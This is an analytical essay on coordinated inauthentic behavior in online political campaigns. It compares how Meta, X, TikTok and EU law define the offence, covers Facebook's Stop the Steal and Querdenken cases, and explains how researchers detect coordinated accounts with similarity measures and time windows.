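Prosecutors accuse the businessman Bogdan Peșchir of rewarding influencers and voters who supported Georgescu. Georgescu had declared no campaign spending. In March 2025 they charged Peșchir with 265 counts of voter bribery worth $879,000, VSquare reported. The October 2026 indictment has 874 counts but a smaller total, just under $300,000 in virtual gifts and cryptocurrency, according to *Finanțatorul lui Călin Georgescu pe TikTok, trimis în judecată* (Pușcaș, 2026). A court has yet to try the case.

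Inferring the sponsor of the 130 influencers from the candidate who benefited would have given the wrong answer. Asking whether the influencers acted in good faith does not help much either, since they may have misled viewers without knowing the whole story themselves. Viewers had the same interest in knowing that someone had paid for the videos, whether the money came from the Liberals, a businessman or a foreign state.

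### Where the speakers are

Elections should be decided by the people who live under the result, and a council member who counts posts about rents wants to hear from residents. So when Internet Research Agency staff posed as Americans, they misled their readers in a way that mattered, even when they argued for positions many Americans held.

Outsiders may legitimately take part in other people's politics, as do McCarthy and Zald's "conscience constituents," who support a movement without standing to benefit directly from its success. People who live under repressive governments often hide their location to protect themselves, just as others hide their names. But someone abroad misleads a council by falsely claiming to be a resident, for example by writing "as a tenant in this city." A supporter who doesn't say where she lives has not made that claim, though readers may assume she is local.

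### Harm and coercion

A focus on deception can miss serious harm, which is one argument for judging campaigns only by the damage they do. CJR reports that, according to an internal Facebook document, the company's emphasis on fake accounts had kept it from acting against real people who were planning an insurrection before January 6, 2021.

Harm is a difficult test because people disagree about it for the same reasons they disagree about politics. A ban on threats or incitement avoids some of this disagreement, but it applies equally to one person or a thousand, so it does not depend on coordination. Harassment is an exception. If a thousand people each send one rude message to the same tenant, each message may be within the rules even though together they drive her offline. Coordination would cause this harm even if every sender used a real name.

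Coercion can make a campaign misleading even when every account is genuine. Suppose a property company orders its 500 employees to post against the rent cap and checks that they do. The accounts belong to real residents who use their real names, and their profiles may mention their employer, but readers can learn almost nothing from the posts about what the employees think.

Unions complicate this test because they compel people too. Olson thought that free riding made compulsory membership and picket lines essential to unionism. Members who voted against a strike may have to join it anyway. It seems reasonable to treat an obligation to pay dues or honor a strike differently from an obligation to express an opinion, because a strike reflects a group's decision, while a post should reflect what one person thinks.

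### A sharp line or a matter of degree

Cases like these lead douek to argue that nobody can define CIB clearly. She says that almost everyone online tries to game the algorithms a little, and that there is no obvious point at which coordination becomes too tight or an account becomes fake. She asks how many accounts make a network, and whether a false name, location or financial tie is enough to make an account fake. She also objects that the companies hold nearly all the information needed to answer these questions.

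Facebook's head of security replied by drawing the line at fake accounts or an attempt to mislead the site's own users. That line is easier to apply evenly, because a moderator does not have to decide whether a cause is good, and it is compatible with much of douek's argument. Driving speed is a matter of degree too, and the law still sets a limit. But speed itself makes driving dangerous, whereas the number of fake accounts is only a rough guide to whether a campaign misleads anyone. That guide works for the contractor but fails for the Daily Wire Pages and Turning Point Action's teenagers.

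The Tulsa prank is a problem for both positions. It began with a TikTok video by a grandmother in Iowa. Participants deleted their videos after a day or two to hide the plan, and shared advice on how to get phone numbers to reserve seats under false details. Those reservations worked much like fake accounts, but they were on the Trump campaign's system, not Facebook's. Facebook's answer therefore explains why the company had nothing to enforce, but leaves open whether the prank was legitimate.

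In Slate, douek imagines QAnon followers using the same trick against a Biden rally, or young Russians signing up for protests against lockdowns. She was happy with the teenagers' prank, but argues that no rule can make an exception for "CIB for good," because people will never agree on what is good. One can defend the prank without such an exception, because the deception had a single target and, unlike the contractor's, was designed to come out on the night of the rally, when the seats stayed empty. Anyone who accepts that defense has to accept it for the QAnon version too, while a strict test of numbers would rule out both.

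### Which tests survive

Two tests work in most of these cases. The first is whether a campaign seriously misleads its audience about how many people willingly support it. Support isn't willing if people are coerced or are paid to post things they don't believe. The second is whether the campaign conceals a sponsor who pays for the appearance of support. False names and locations matter mainly when they help a campaign mislead people about its support or hide its sponsor. Harm is a separate reason to act, and it can apply to honest campaigns too.

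| Campaign | Did it overstate its willing supporters? | Did it hide who paid? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tenants' union | By one account | No |
| Contractor | Yes, by hundreds | Yes |
| Bloomberg's organizers | Only if some did not support him | Not those who identified themselves |
| Turning Point Action's teenagers | Only if they did not mean it | Yes |
| Romanian influencers | Unclear, since they named no candidate | Yes |
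| Tulsa prank | Yes, to the Trump campaign | Nobody paid |

Reasonable people still disagree about whether it is legitimate to pay people to say what they already believe. Some see no difference between a teenager paid to share her own views and a charity's press officer. Others reply that readers know a press officer is paid but may not know that the teenager is. People also disagree about how large a sponsor must be before the case for disclosure outweighs its right to privacy. A rule that exposed the donors to a persecuted minority's campaign would repeat Alabama's mistake of demanding the NAACP's membership lists.

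The disagreement over enforcement is more practical. Both surviving tests depend on facts that outsiders rarely see, such as how many people are behind a set of accounts, whether they were free to refuse, and what a contract says, so enforcers have to rely on something more visible. Fake accounts are a defensible substitute, but a moderator who treats them as the test itself will remove the pseudonymous tenant and leave the paid teenager alone.

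## Where do platform rules draw the line?

Meta, X and TikTok all forbid what the contractor does, but each describes the offense differently, and what happens to the tenants' union depends on those differences. Meta's rule is the most elaborate, and the company has rewritten it several times.

### Meta's chain of definitions

Meta's current policy, *Inauthentic Behavior*, defines such behavior as using "inauthentic assets" (accounts, Pages, Groups or similar properties) to deceive Meta or its users about who an audience is or where it comes from, to evade enforcement, or to turn the reporting tools against others. Meta describes the assets as a network controlled by "the same individual or individuals."

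Meta classes inauthentic behavior as coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB) when it is particularly sophisticated, relies centrally on false identities, and uses adversarial methods to evade detection or look authentic. CIB becomes foreign interference when the operators are in a different country from the audience they target. Because foreign interference must first meet the conditions for CIB, emigrants who campaign about the country they left do not commit it merely by living abroad. Meta also forbids people to claim that they do any of this, so a contractor who advertises 5,000 fake accounts breaks the rules even if he has none.

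The two invented campaigns differ mainly on the requirement of common control. The contractor operates all 500 of his accounts. The union writes the posts and picks the hour, but each member holds her own password and can refuse to post, so the campaign falls outside the definition even if the posts are identical.

Meta has interpreted "control" loosely at least once. Its *Q2/Q3 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) describes how Meta removed 67 Facebook accounts and 70 Pages run by freelance social media managers, mainly in eight African countries, probably for people in Russia. The freelancers worked independently of one another, but Meta inferred that they took instructions from a single source because they ran nearly the same advertisements, often within two days of each other, and misspelled the same words to hide them from its filters. Meta had no evidence that most of the freelancers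 knew who was behind the work.

That removal is still easy to defend, because the Pages posed as local news outlets and the people behind them often returned with fake accounts after Meta removed them. But if instructions from a common source amount to control, the union's toolkit is some evidence of control too. The members would then depend for protection on the other half of the definition, which requires that the accounts be inauthentic.

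### What Meta has taken out of the rule

The first stand-alone version, which Gleicher announced in October 2019, covered misleading people about the identity or purpose of whoever was behind an account, or about the source or popularity of content. It did not require the accounts to be fake or to have a common owner. Fake accounts mattered only at the next level, CIB. The 14 Daily Wire Pages, whose accounts were real, could arguably have counted as ordinary inauthentic behavior under that wording.

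Over the next six years, Meta limited the rule to inauthentic assets under common control and added the condition that CIB operators "primarily seek to manipulate public debate." Its threat report for the first quarter of 2025 still described CIB as an effort to manipulate public debate (Meta, 2025). Meta announced the latest rewrite in a December 11, 2025, update to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), saying it was simplifying and refining the policy.

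| Does the rule cover or require this? | October 2019 | Just before December 2025 | Since December 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common control of the accounts | Not required | Required | Required |
| Deception about popularity | Yes | Yes | No longer listed |
| Deception about who owns or controls a network | Not in the first version | Yes | No longer listed |
| CIB must aim mainly at public debate | No | Yes | No |
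| Foreign interference | CIB on behalf of a foreign actor | CIB by operators outside the target country | Unchanged |
| A government's operation against its own citizens | Grouped with foreign interference | A category of its own | No separate category |

Meta has removed the wording that came closest to testing whether a campaign overstates its support or hides its sponsor. This doesn't help the contractor, because his invented residents still deceive people about the identity of an audience. The change matters more for someone who inflates a number without inventing anybody, such as a candidate who buys 2,000 blank accounts to follow his Page. The old text clearly covered this, but now one would have to argue that it deceives people about the "origin of an audience."

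Meta still bans buying, selling or exchanging engagement under its spam rules, and it forbids advertisers to use inauthentic assets to mislead people about the popularity or purpose of their content. The candidate's followers therefore now fall mainly under the spam rules.

Platform rules can also cover deception about numbers when it involves a false identity. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a campaign in which the Russian state-linked organization ANO Dialog and a Russian PR firm polled people with leading questions, then advertised the results as trustworthy statistics. In Moldova, the pollster was a fictitious research institute. A real polling company using the same questions would have misled Moldovans about public opinion just as badly, but without a false identity.

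In another respect the rule has become broader, because it no longer requires a political aim. An elaborate network of false identities that sells T-shirts could qualify as CIB, whereas in 2020 Gleicher generally put such moneymaking schemes in the lesser category. Investigators may find the new rule easier to apply because they don't have to establish a motive, but a 2026 count of CIB networks may include cases that an earlier count would have left out.

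Meta has also changed its definition of foreign interference, which used to depend on whom the operators work for and now depends on where they are. Suppose a Russian client hires one freelancer in Lagos to run fake accounts aimed at Nigerians. This is foreign interference under the 2019 wording, but under the current wording it depends on whether Meta counts the client as an operator.

The last change can protect bystanders. In 2019, Gleicher promised to remove all accounts directly involved in a domestic CIB campaign, including authentic ones. Meta now adds that when operators manage, target or co-opt a genuine community, it may remove the operators and let the community stay. This could help in cases like the 2018 protest in Washington, where a fake Page and local groups shared one event, although Meta decides whether to spare the community.

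### X permits coordination and forbids much of what it involves

Unlike Meta's policy, X's *Authenticity* (2025) states what campaigners may do. It allows people to continue "authentically coordinating with others" to express views or to support or oppose a cause, but only "in a non-violative manner." They must therefore also follow X's other rules, several of which prohibit things ordinary campaigns do.

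X forbids "repeatedly posting identical or nearly identical posts," a practice known as copypasta. Each tenant in the union posts one text once, but anyone who reads the hashtag sees every text about fifty times. The rule's wording better fits a single account that repeats itself, but X does not make clear whether it also applies to the union.

X's ban on exchanging engagement is a bigger danger to the union. People may not coordinate to trade likes, replies, reposts or follows, and a toolkit that ends with "and please repost each other!" would have 500 members doing almost exactly that. X also forbids using a popular hashtag to draw attention to an "initiative". Read literally, this covers a union that adds the council's own hashtag to its posts about the rent cap. Hopefully nobody enforces the rule this way, but the members' only protection is the word "authentically".

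X is more relaxed about names and doesn't require people to show their real identity. One person may run up to ten accounts with different purposes, such as a personal account and a pseudonymous one, but may not post substantially similar content from several accounts. The forty pseudonymous tenants comply with these rules. The organizer breaks them because she used two accounts to post for the same campaign, though X may let her choose one account to keep. The contractor breaks the rule on similar content 500 times, and also breaks the rule against fake personas.

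Besides suspending accounts, X can leave posts out of search results and trends. For a campaign that wants a hashtag to be visible the evening before a vote, that could be as damaging as suspension, and an appeal would probably come too late.

### TikTok and the EU's Digital Services Act

TikTok's definition is wider than Meta's. *Integrity and Authenticity* (TikTok, 2023) defined a covert influence operation as an attempt to sway public opinion while misleading the company or its users about an account's identity, origin, operating location, popularity or purpose. The definition did not require a network, common control or any sophistication, so one person with one account could qualify. TikTok allowed multiple accounts unless their purpose was deceptive, and it banned invented personas only if the person behind them had shown an intent to mislead.

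TikTok has since revised its guidelines. ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, recorded in July 2026 that TikTok still barred accounts that "mislead or try to manipulate our platform." ConductAtlas reports that the version in force since September 24, 2026 differs from the previous one only in its rules on regulated goods.

TikTok has also gone further than Meta on payment. Its 2023 policy banned paid political promotion, including by creators who took money to support or oppose a candidate. As written, this covers the influencers hired to promote Michael Bloomberg, whether or not they disclosed the fee. The policy fits the 130 Romanian influencers less well because they named no candidate, and it does not mention campaigns on issues such as a rent cap.

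The EU's Digital Services Act puts duties on companies and does not tell users how to campaign. Article 34 requires very large platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess the risks their services pose to elections and civic debate, among other things. They must consider how intentional manipulation contributes to those risks, including "inauthentic use or automated exploitation of the service." They must then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks they find.

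The Act's articles don't define inauthentic use, though its preamble gives fake accounts and bots as examples. The contractor's accounts clearly fit those examples, while the union's pseudonymous members may or may not. Article 34 also requires companies to assess risks to freedom of expression, so a company that deletes genuine campaigns to be safe creates another risk that it must address. EU law gives companies reasons to act against the contractor and leave the union alone, but companies must still write the rule that distinguishes them.

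### The union and the contractor under each rule

| Who posts | Meta | X | TikTok (2023 text) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tenant under her own name | Allowed | Allowed, unless she trades likes or reposts | Allowed |
| Tenant under a pseudonym | Not inauthentic behavior by itself, but breaks Facebook's naming rule | Allowed | Allowed, unless she sets out to mislead |
| Organizer with two accounts | Inauthentic behavior if the second account poses as another tenant | Forbidden if both post the campaign's text | Allowed, unless the purpose is deceptive |
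| Contractor | CIB | Forbidden as fake personas and as duplicate accounts | Covert influence operation |

Meta's naming rule is separate from its policy on inauthentic behavior. The 2024 version of Meta's account rules required people to join Facebook under the name they use in everyday life, and Meta gave accountability as the reason. A tenant who uses another name to hide from her landlord could therefore lose her account without taking part in any inauthentic campaign, and a landlord who wanted to weaken her tenants' union could report her.

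All three companies treat the contractor the same way, so their choice of definition matters most for the 41 union accounts that don't use a member's everyday name. None of them has an obvious rule against the property company ordering its 500 employees to post under their own names.

### Stop the Steal

Rules against deception did little to help Facebook after the November 2020 US presidential election, when Donald Trump's supporters organized under the slogan "Stop the Steal" to deny that he had lost. BuzzFeed News' *Hindsight Is 20/20* first reported on Facebook's internal study of the movement, and BuzzFeed News then published the study in full.

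The first Stop the Steal Group appeared on election night. Facebook disabled it for hate speech and calls for violence in the comments, and others quickly replaced it. Staff judged each Group, Page and post separately. Most posts broke no rule, and the company could remove a Group only after its violations passed a threshold. Members of a task force on harmful networks, who wrote the study, admitted that it was very hard at the time to tell a coordinated effort to discredit the election from the free expression of frightened users.

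They later found extensive coordination. Invitations brought in 67 percent of the people who joined the Groups, and 0.3 percent of inviters sent 30 percent of the invitations, about 140 times as many per person as the other inviters. In the largest Group, 137 people had each invited at least 500 others, and 88 of them were administrators of other Stop the Steal Groups. The study estimates that 125 of the 137 hid where they lived.

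Olson's theory predicts that a handful of organizers will do most of the recruiting in genuine campaigns too, and the task force did not treat this pattern as proof of wrongdoing. It noted that a democratic or human rights movement might use the same techniques to grow quickly, and that 82 percent of inviters had invited fewer than ten people. It based its case for harm on what people posted. Users in the part of the network where the slogans circulated produced 33 percent more hate speech and 31 percent more incitement than the wider community around them. These are relative figures from Facebook's own measurements, and they don't show how common such posts were.

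The study also followed the Patriot Party, a rival movement that recruited from Stop the Steal and wanted a new political party. Facebook acted against it earlier, partly by limiting the features of Groups that people joined in large numbers after losing another Group. The evidence that the two movements formed one network is mixed. Among the Groups Facebook acted on, only 1.1 percent of Stop the Steal members joined a Patriot Party Group, and the two sets of Groups shared three of roughly 1,000 administrators. But users were 6 percent more likely to use the term "Patriot Party" where Stop the Steal messages circulated. A company that acts against networks has to decide where each one ends, and these figures could support treating the movements as either one network or two.

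The paper concluded that Facebook had "little policy around coordinated authentic harm," since most of the administrators were real people. It left open what the company should do about a movement that is genuine but harmful and violates the spirit of Facebook's rules.

### The 2021 policy and Querdenken

Facebook partly answered this question on September 16, 2021, when *Removing New Types of Harmful Networks* (Gleicher, 2021) defined "coordinated social harm" as campaigns by mostly authentic users who organize to break Facebook's rules systematically and cause harm on or off the site. When a tightly organized group repeatedly violates the content rules, the company may reduce the reach of the network's core or disable the core's accounts, Pages and Groups.

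Facebook first applied the policy to a network linked to Querdenken, a German movement against COVID-19 restrictions. It removed nearly 150 accounts, Pages and Groups, according to DW's *Facebook deletes accounts of German anti-lockdown group* (2021), and blocked links to the network's websites. Gleicher reported that the network's operators had repeatedly posted health misinformation, hate speech and incitement, and typically portrayed violence as the way to overturn the restrictions. They used duplicate accounts as well as authentic ones, so even this case involved some deception. Facebook did not ban all Querdenken content.

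The policy would have solved only part of the Stop the Steal problem. It applies to groups whose members repeatedly break content rules, but the task force had worried about a movement in which most individual posts broke none. Facebook could have used it against organizers who kept reopening Groups full of threats, but probably not against the thousands of people who repeated the claim that the election had been stolen.

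### Should the rules reach real people?

The practical argument for the policy is that removing posts one by one doesn't stop an organized group. In the University of Michigan School of Information's *Lampe lauds Facebook’s removal of misinformation account network* (2021), Cliff Lampe, a professor of information, compared removing individual posts to stamping on cockroaches. The Stop the Steal Groups support this point because the same people ran the replacement Groups.

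Rules against coordinated harassment are the easiest to justify. Culliford (2021) reported for Reuters that Facebook was extending the tactics it used against fake accounts to groups of real users who flood a target with comments (brigading) or mass-report someone's account. X forbids organizing others to misuse its reporting tools, and TikTok has barred users from encouraging others to leave abusive comments or file false reports.

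Another argument for drawing the line at fake accounts is that organizers then know how to stay within the rules. Gleicher wrote that some operators deliberately blur authentic and inauthentic activity, and the hiring of the freelancers in Africa is a later example.

The strongest objection to Facebook's policy on coordinated social harm concerns neutrality. Facebook had defended its rules on inauthentic behavior by promising to judge conduct, not content, which allowed it to apply them even to causes it liked. A finding of coordinated social harm depends on what people said and on the company's own definition of misinformation. Nation Thailand's *Facebook announces new policy against coordinated social harm* (2021) points out that Facebook was moving beyond inauthenticity as the main test for forbidden behavior, and that this might lower the bar for bans. Facebook first used the policy days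 before a German federal election, as Macau Daily Times' *The Big Delete* notes. The timing doesn't show political motives, but people can be expected to ask about them when a company removes a protest movement's Pages in the last days of a campaign.

Verfassungsblog's *Facebook suspends accounts of German Covid-19-deniers* (2021) accepts that the accounts spread misinformation but objects that Facebook had no legal basis for removing them beyond its own Community Standards. A private company doesn't normally need a statute to enforce its terms, so the objection is stronger against a site that dominates public debate than against a small forum.

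Action against a network can also punish people for what their associates did. Gleicher did not publish how many violations the Querdenken network had committed or how they were spread among the nearly 150 accounts, Pages and Groups, so outsiders cannot tell whether everyone who lost an account deserved to. David Agranovich, Facebook's threat disruption director, acknowledged the difficulty at a press briefing where, according to SpaceDaily, he said the company had to distinguish people who "organically come together to organize for social change" from adversarial networks.

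A company could answer much of this objection by penalizing only people who broke a rule or organized others to break one. It could still act against those who keep reopening banned Groups. Suppose a dozen members of the tenants' union threaten a landlord on the union's Page. Removing only those members would leave the campaign intact, whereas removing the core of the network would also take down the Page and its organizers' accounts, perhaps the day before the council votes.

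## How do detectors turn the rule into a measurement?

Whether an account breaks the rules of Meta, X or TikTok depends mostly on who controls it, whether its identity is false, and what its owner wants readers to believe. Public posts rarely reveal any of this. A detector therefore needs a specification that turns a contested idea such as inauthenticity into something a computer can count. Most researchers count how often accounts do the same things, because people who act independently seldom match each other closely for long.

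*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual method in general form. The method needs no examples of known fake accounts. The analyst guesses what suspicious behavior would look like, measures how similar each pair of accounts is in that respect, links the most similar pairs and examines the groups that form. Pacheco and colleagues treat a "surprising lack of independence" as evidence of coordination, but they add that the method cannot show whether the accounts are authentic or what their owners intend.

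### From posts to a similarity score

The analyst first chooses a trace, a kind of behavior that accounts can have in common, such as reposting the same posts, sharing the same links or images, or posting at the same times. Mannocci and colleagues find that most studies rely on a single trace, usually reposts. A detector built on reposts will miss all of the contractor's accounts if they publish only their own posts.

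The analyst then discards accounts with too little activity, since two accounts that have each posted once could easily match by accident. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior integrating evidence from multiple indicators*, studied reposts, hashtags and links on Twitter, and kept only accounts with at least ten relevant posts for one of the three. In their data, 124 of 699 accounts from one Chinese operation passed, as did 227 of 2,519 from one Iranian operation. This filter would also remove every account in the rent campaign, because the tenants and the contractor's accounts each post only once.

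So suppose that the campaign runs for a month instead, and that the union's toolkit lists links to share about rents. The analyst represents each account as a vector, a list with one number for every item in the data. The number is zero if the account never shared the item, and otherwise it is a weight:

weight = times the account shared the item × ln(1 + N / n)

Here N is the number of accounts in the data and n is the number that shared the item. This is TF-IDF weighting, which gives popular items less weight because two people who share the day's biggest news story are less likely to know each other than two who share an obscure pamphlet. In data covering 10,000 accounts, a link that 5,000 of them shared gets a weight of about 1.1, and a link that 500 shared gets about 3.0.

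The usual measure of similarity between accounts a and b is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (√(a₁² + a₂² + …) × √(b₁² + b₂² + …))

The cosine similarity of two accounts is 0 if they have no items in common and 1 if they post the same items in the same proportions. Suppose two tenants each post ten links, the same nine from the toolkit and one that each found alone. If every link has a weight of 1, their similarity is 9 / (√10 × √10) = 0.9. Two of the contractor's accounts would also have a similarity of 0.9 if he gave them the same nine links and a different tenth link each.

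The weights can change this figure. If 500 accounts shared each toolkit link and 5,000 shared each of the two odd links, the similarity rises to 0.99. If the nine common links are the popular ones and the odd links are rare, it falls to 0.54. The weighting therefore helps detectors avoid flagging people who follow the same news, but it doesn't help the union, because the union's own material is rare outside the union.

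### Which links to keep

Ten thousand accounts form about 50 million pairs, and the analyst has to decide which are similar enough to link. Pacheco and colleagues kept the most similar 1 percent of links in one study and the top 0.5 percent in two others. A percentage cutoff always leaves some links to investigate, even if every account acts independently, while a fixed cutoff may leave almost none. In *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election* (2020), Nizzoli, Tardelli and colleagues tried a cutoff of 0.9 on accounts that had discussed the election, and only six links remained, compared with 276,775 under their own statistical filter.

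Mannocci and colleagues complain that researchers typically choose these cutoffs arbitrarily. A cutoff that suits reposts may also be far too low for hashtags, because people choose from fewer hashtags and so match more often.

Silva and colleagues replace the cutoff with a comparison against chance. If the items in a list of every share were shuffled among the accounts, each account would be as active as before and each item as popular, but nobody would be coordinating. Silva and colleagues approximated this shuffle 100,000 times for each combination of activity levels. The p-value is the proportion of these runs that produced a similarity at least as high as the real one, so a small p-value means that chance rarely produces so close a match.

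In data on a Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts had almost the same similarity in their use of hashtags, about 0.74, but the p-value was below 0.01 for the less active pair and above 0.9 for the more active pair. Busy accounts overlap a lot by chance. Among equally active pairs, the median similarity that chance alone produced rose from about 0.2 for accounts with ten hashtag uses to more than 0.9 for accounts with 500. A fixed similarity cutoff would therefore flag many people for posting all day, as the most committed members of a real campaign do.

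The comparison adjusts for activity and popularity but not for shared interests, as Silva and colleagues acknowledge. Tenants who care about rents will share more of the same links than a random shuffle predicts, even if no union exists.

Silva and colleagues also combine traces by multiplying their p-values, so a pair with a p-value of 0.01 for hashtags and 0.01 for links scores 0.0001. They point out that this score is not a true probability, because the traces are not independent. This matters a lot for the union, since the same toolkit supplies both the hashtags and the links.

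### How close in time is suspicious?

Many detectors count a match only if two accounts act at nearly the same time. The studies in Mannocci and colleagues' survey use windows from one second to eleven days. They report that inauthentic or harmful coordination often shows up in short windows, while loosely organized human activity takes longer ones to detect.

In *A Synchronized Action Framework for Detection of Coordination on Social Media*, Magelinski, Ng and Carley (2022) argue for short windows because they worry that a detector able to find coordination in general would help the state act against protesters. Police already use social media to find and arrest organizers. They therefore look only for accounts that repeatedly do the same thing within five minutes of each other. They argue that genuine organizers may get people to talk about a subject on the same day but are unlikely to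 work on so short a timescale.

Magelinski and colleagues also corrected an error in earlier methods by comparing posts directly instead of dividing the day into fixed blocks. With fixed blocks, if one account uses a hashtag at 1:04 and another at 1:06, a boundary at 1:05 separates the posts even though they are only two minutes apart. If the blocks are five minutes long and the gaps between posts are spread evenly between zero and five minutes, this loses half of the matches.

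Their argument gives the tenants some protection on the evening before the vote. Fifty members post each of the ten texts during the hour. If each picks a minute at random, about 16 percent of the pairs who post the same text do so within five minutes of each other. This cuts the coordination network from about 12,000 links to about 2,000, though the average tenant is still linked to about eight others. The links are weak because each rests on one match. Over a month, however, the same members might respond to the same phone reminders within minutes every time. Magelinski and colleagues assume that genuine organizers don't do this, but they did not test the assumption on a sample of verified campaigns. The Greek protesters who set their alarm clocks for the same time are at least a partial counterexample.

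A 2026 method by Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues, in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, avoids a sharp cutoff by letting a match count for less as the delay grows:

strength of one match = e^(−β × delay) / (n − 1)

n is the number of accounts that shared the item, and β sets how quickly a match's strength falls as the time between posts grows. Suppose 50 accounts post a text and β is 0.1 per minute. Two that post one minute apart get a strength of about 0.018, and two that post half an hour apart get about 0.001. The method adds up these strengths over all matches separately for reposts, hashtags, mentions and links, with a different β for each, and then looks for groups that are close across all four.

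Iannucci and colleagues compared this method with 19 alternatives, some of them partial versions of the same method, on 26 sets of accounts from labeled influence operations. It had the best average rank, 3.1, on a measure they designed, which rewards large groups made up mostly of the operation's accounts. Across all six measures it came second, behind a simpler method that matches accounts mentioning the same users at about the same time. Methods that relied on a single kind of trace did badly when an operation left few traces of that kind. For example, some methods that counted shared reposts failed on the Iranian campaigns.

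For each trace, the method uses the data to pick the β that separates the accounts into the most distinct groups, so the analyst doesn't have to guess how fast an operation works. But these groups are just as likely to be political parties, fan clubs or unions as malicious operations. Iannucci and colleagues say that a human analyst still has to tell malicious coordination from a grassroots campaign.

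### Who turns up in the clusters

The analyst now extracts clusters from the network and tries to work out what they are. Published examples contain plenty of apparent activists.

Pacheco and colleagues collected 31,772 tweets with images about the 2019 protests in Hong Kong, leaving out retweets. They reduced each image to 384 numbers describing its colors, so that slightly cropped or brightened copies would still match, and dropped accounts that had tweeted fewer than five images. For each pair of accounts, they divided the number of images both had posted by the number of different images posted by either. (For the two tenants with nine links in common, this measure gives 9/11, or 0.82.) The strongest 1 percent of links connected 315 of the 2,945 accounts in three clusters. Two opposed the protests, mostly with Chinese text in their images, and one supported them in English. The method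 applied the same test to both sides, but it could not show which of the three clusters, if any, was a covert operation.

Another of their studies looked for accounts that used the same sequence of five or more hashtags on the same day before the 2018 US midterm elections. The largest group on October 22 had 404 accounts, all posting through an app called Backfire Trump, which tweeted at the president whenever someone died from gun violence. Gun control supporters who let an app post for them are similar to the tenants with their toolkit. One of the smallest groups was a pair of accounts sharing a list of candidates endorsed by the Humane Society Legislative Fund, an animal welfare group.

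Whether these are errors depends on what the detector is for. In other studies, Pacheco and colleagues calculated precision as the share of accounts in a cluster that were "actually coordinated." By that standard, the Backfire Trump accounts were correctly flagged. But a company that removed them for inauthentic behavior would probably have to count them as false positives.

Nizzoli and colleagues score coordination on a scale instead of sorting accounts into coordinated and uncoordinated. They studied the most active 1 percent of retweeters in the month before the 2019 UK election. These 10,782 accounts posted 39 percent of the tweets in the data. The researchers linked accounts by how similar their retweets were, then removed the weakest links step by step and recorded when each community of accounts broke apart. A community that stays connected until only the strongest 10 percent of links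 remain has a coordination score of about 0.9.

The supporters of the main parties formed large communities, with a tightly coordinated core and many loosely connected followers. Small groups had the highest coordination scores. Campaigners against the "loan charge," a tax on people who had used certain avoidance schemes, scored about 0.9. Backto60, which campaigned for women born in the 1950s who had lost out when the state pension age rose, scored about 0.8. A company that removed the most coordinated accounts first would therefore have started with tax and pension campaigners. A group devoted to attacking Labour and its leader, largely over antisemitism, scored about 0.55 but was unusually dense. We would expect these results if a few committed people with a narrow cause shared one another's posts.

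In *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter*, Cinelli, Cresci and colleagues (2022) applied the same similarity measure to the same election but gave each account a yes-or-no label, calling it coordinated if it belonged to the most similar 1 percent of pairs. The coordinated accounts retweeted faster than others and tended to appear earlier in the chain of retweets. Despite the paper's title, the method does not test whether any account is inauthentic, and Cinelli and colleagues concede that researchers have had little success in telling authentic from inauthentic coordination.

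On a larger scale, *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) counts 734,173 coordinated Chinese-language accounts on X, with 495 million posts between May 2024 and March 2026. It classifies accounts as coordinated when several of them post identical or nearly identical text. This is a reasonable way to find spam, but the union's members also post identical text, so the count cannot be used to estimate the number of fake accounts.

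### Stand-ins for authenticity

Mannocci and colleagues separate detection, which finds coordinated groups, from characterization, which tries to establish whether they are authentic, harmful or centrally run. A common stand-in for inauthenticity is a bot score, a program's estimate of how automated an account looks. Pacheco and colleagues could check bot scores in three studies, and in two of them most of the coordinated accounts scored low, as ordinary people do. Nizzoli and colleagues found almost no relationship between bot scores and coordination. The scores would be little use against a contractor whose staff type every post by hand, and the union might score higher than the contractor if it schedules its posts.

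*Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) found that all the usernames in one cluster of accounts that shared identical sequences of hashtags began with the same prefix. That suggests a common creator, though members of a fan club may also choose matching names. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) compares how much 1,140 bots and 1,140 genuine accounts changed over time. The bots used ChatGPT to write posts, including cryptocurrency scams. The two groups' patterns of action changed by similar amounts, so the paper also measures changes in content.

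The table shows how far these measurements are from the questions that the rules ask.

| Question in the rules | What outsiders often measure | Who could be misjudged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does one person control the accounts? | Similar items at similar times | Members who follow a toolkit |
| Are the identities false? | Bot scores | Members who schedule posts, and fake accounts that people run by hand |
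| Do the accounts exaggerate support? | The size of the cluster | Any real campaign of the same size |

### Testing on campaigns the detector has not seen

Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020), in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, tested whether patterns of coordination could separate influence operations from legitimate groups. They used ten campaigns that Twitter had removed and linked to governments or other sponsors. For comparison, they collected tweets from 527 accounts of members of the US Congress, 568 of British members of Parliament, 818 of academic and professional security researchers, and 543 random users. Politicians and researchers suited the comparison because they coordinate openly, for example to promote a bill or a conference.

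Vargas and colleagues trained a classifier to classify the activity of a whole community on a given day or week, not individual accounts. For each case, they built six networks. One connected accounts in the community that retweeted each other. The other five connected accounts that, within a minute of each other, posted the same text, retweeted the same accounts, used the same hashtag, mentioned the same user or shared the same link. They described each network by seven statistics, such as the number of accounts and the average number of connections per account, which gave the classifier 42 numbers per case. They trained it on the previous 60 days and then applied it to new activity.

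They reported precision and recall, the share of campaign activity that the classifier caught, and combined the two as F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is close to the lower of precision and recall when the two differ widely, so a classifier can't earn a high score by flagging everything. The results are for weekly activity, averaged over many runs.

| Test | Precision | Recall | F1 |
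| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same campaigns as in training | 0.985 | 0.982 | 0.980 |
| Unseen campaigns, 5 campaigns to 15 legitimate groups | 0.602 | 0.877 | 0.709 |
| Unseen campaigns, 2 campaigns to 18 legitimate groups | 0.283 | 0.715 | 0.397 |

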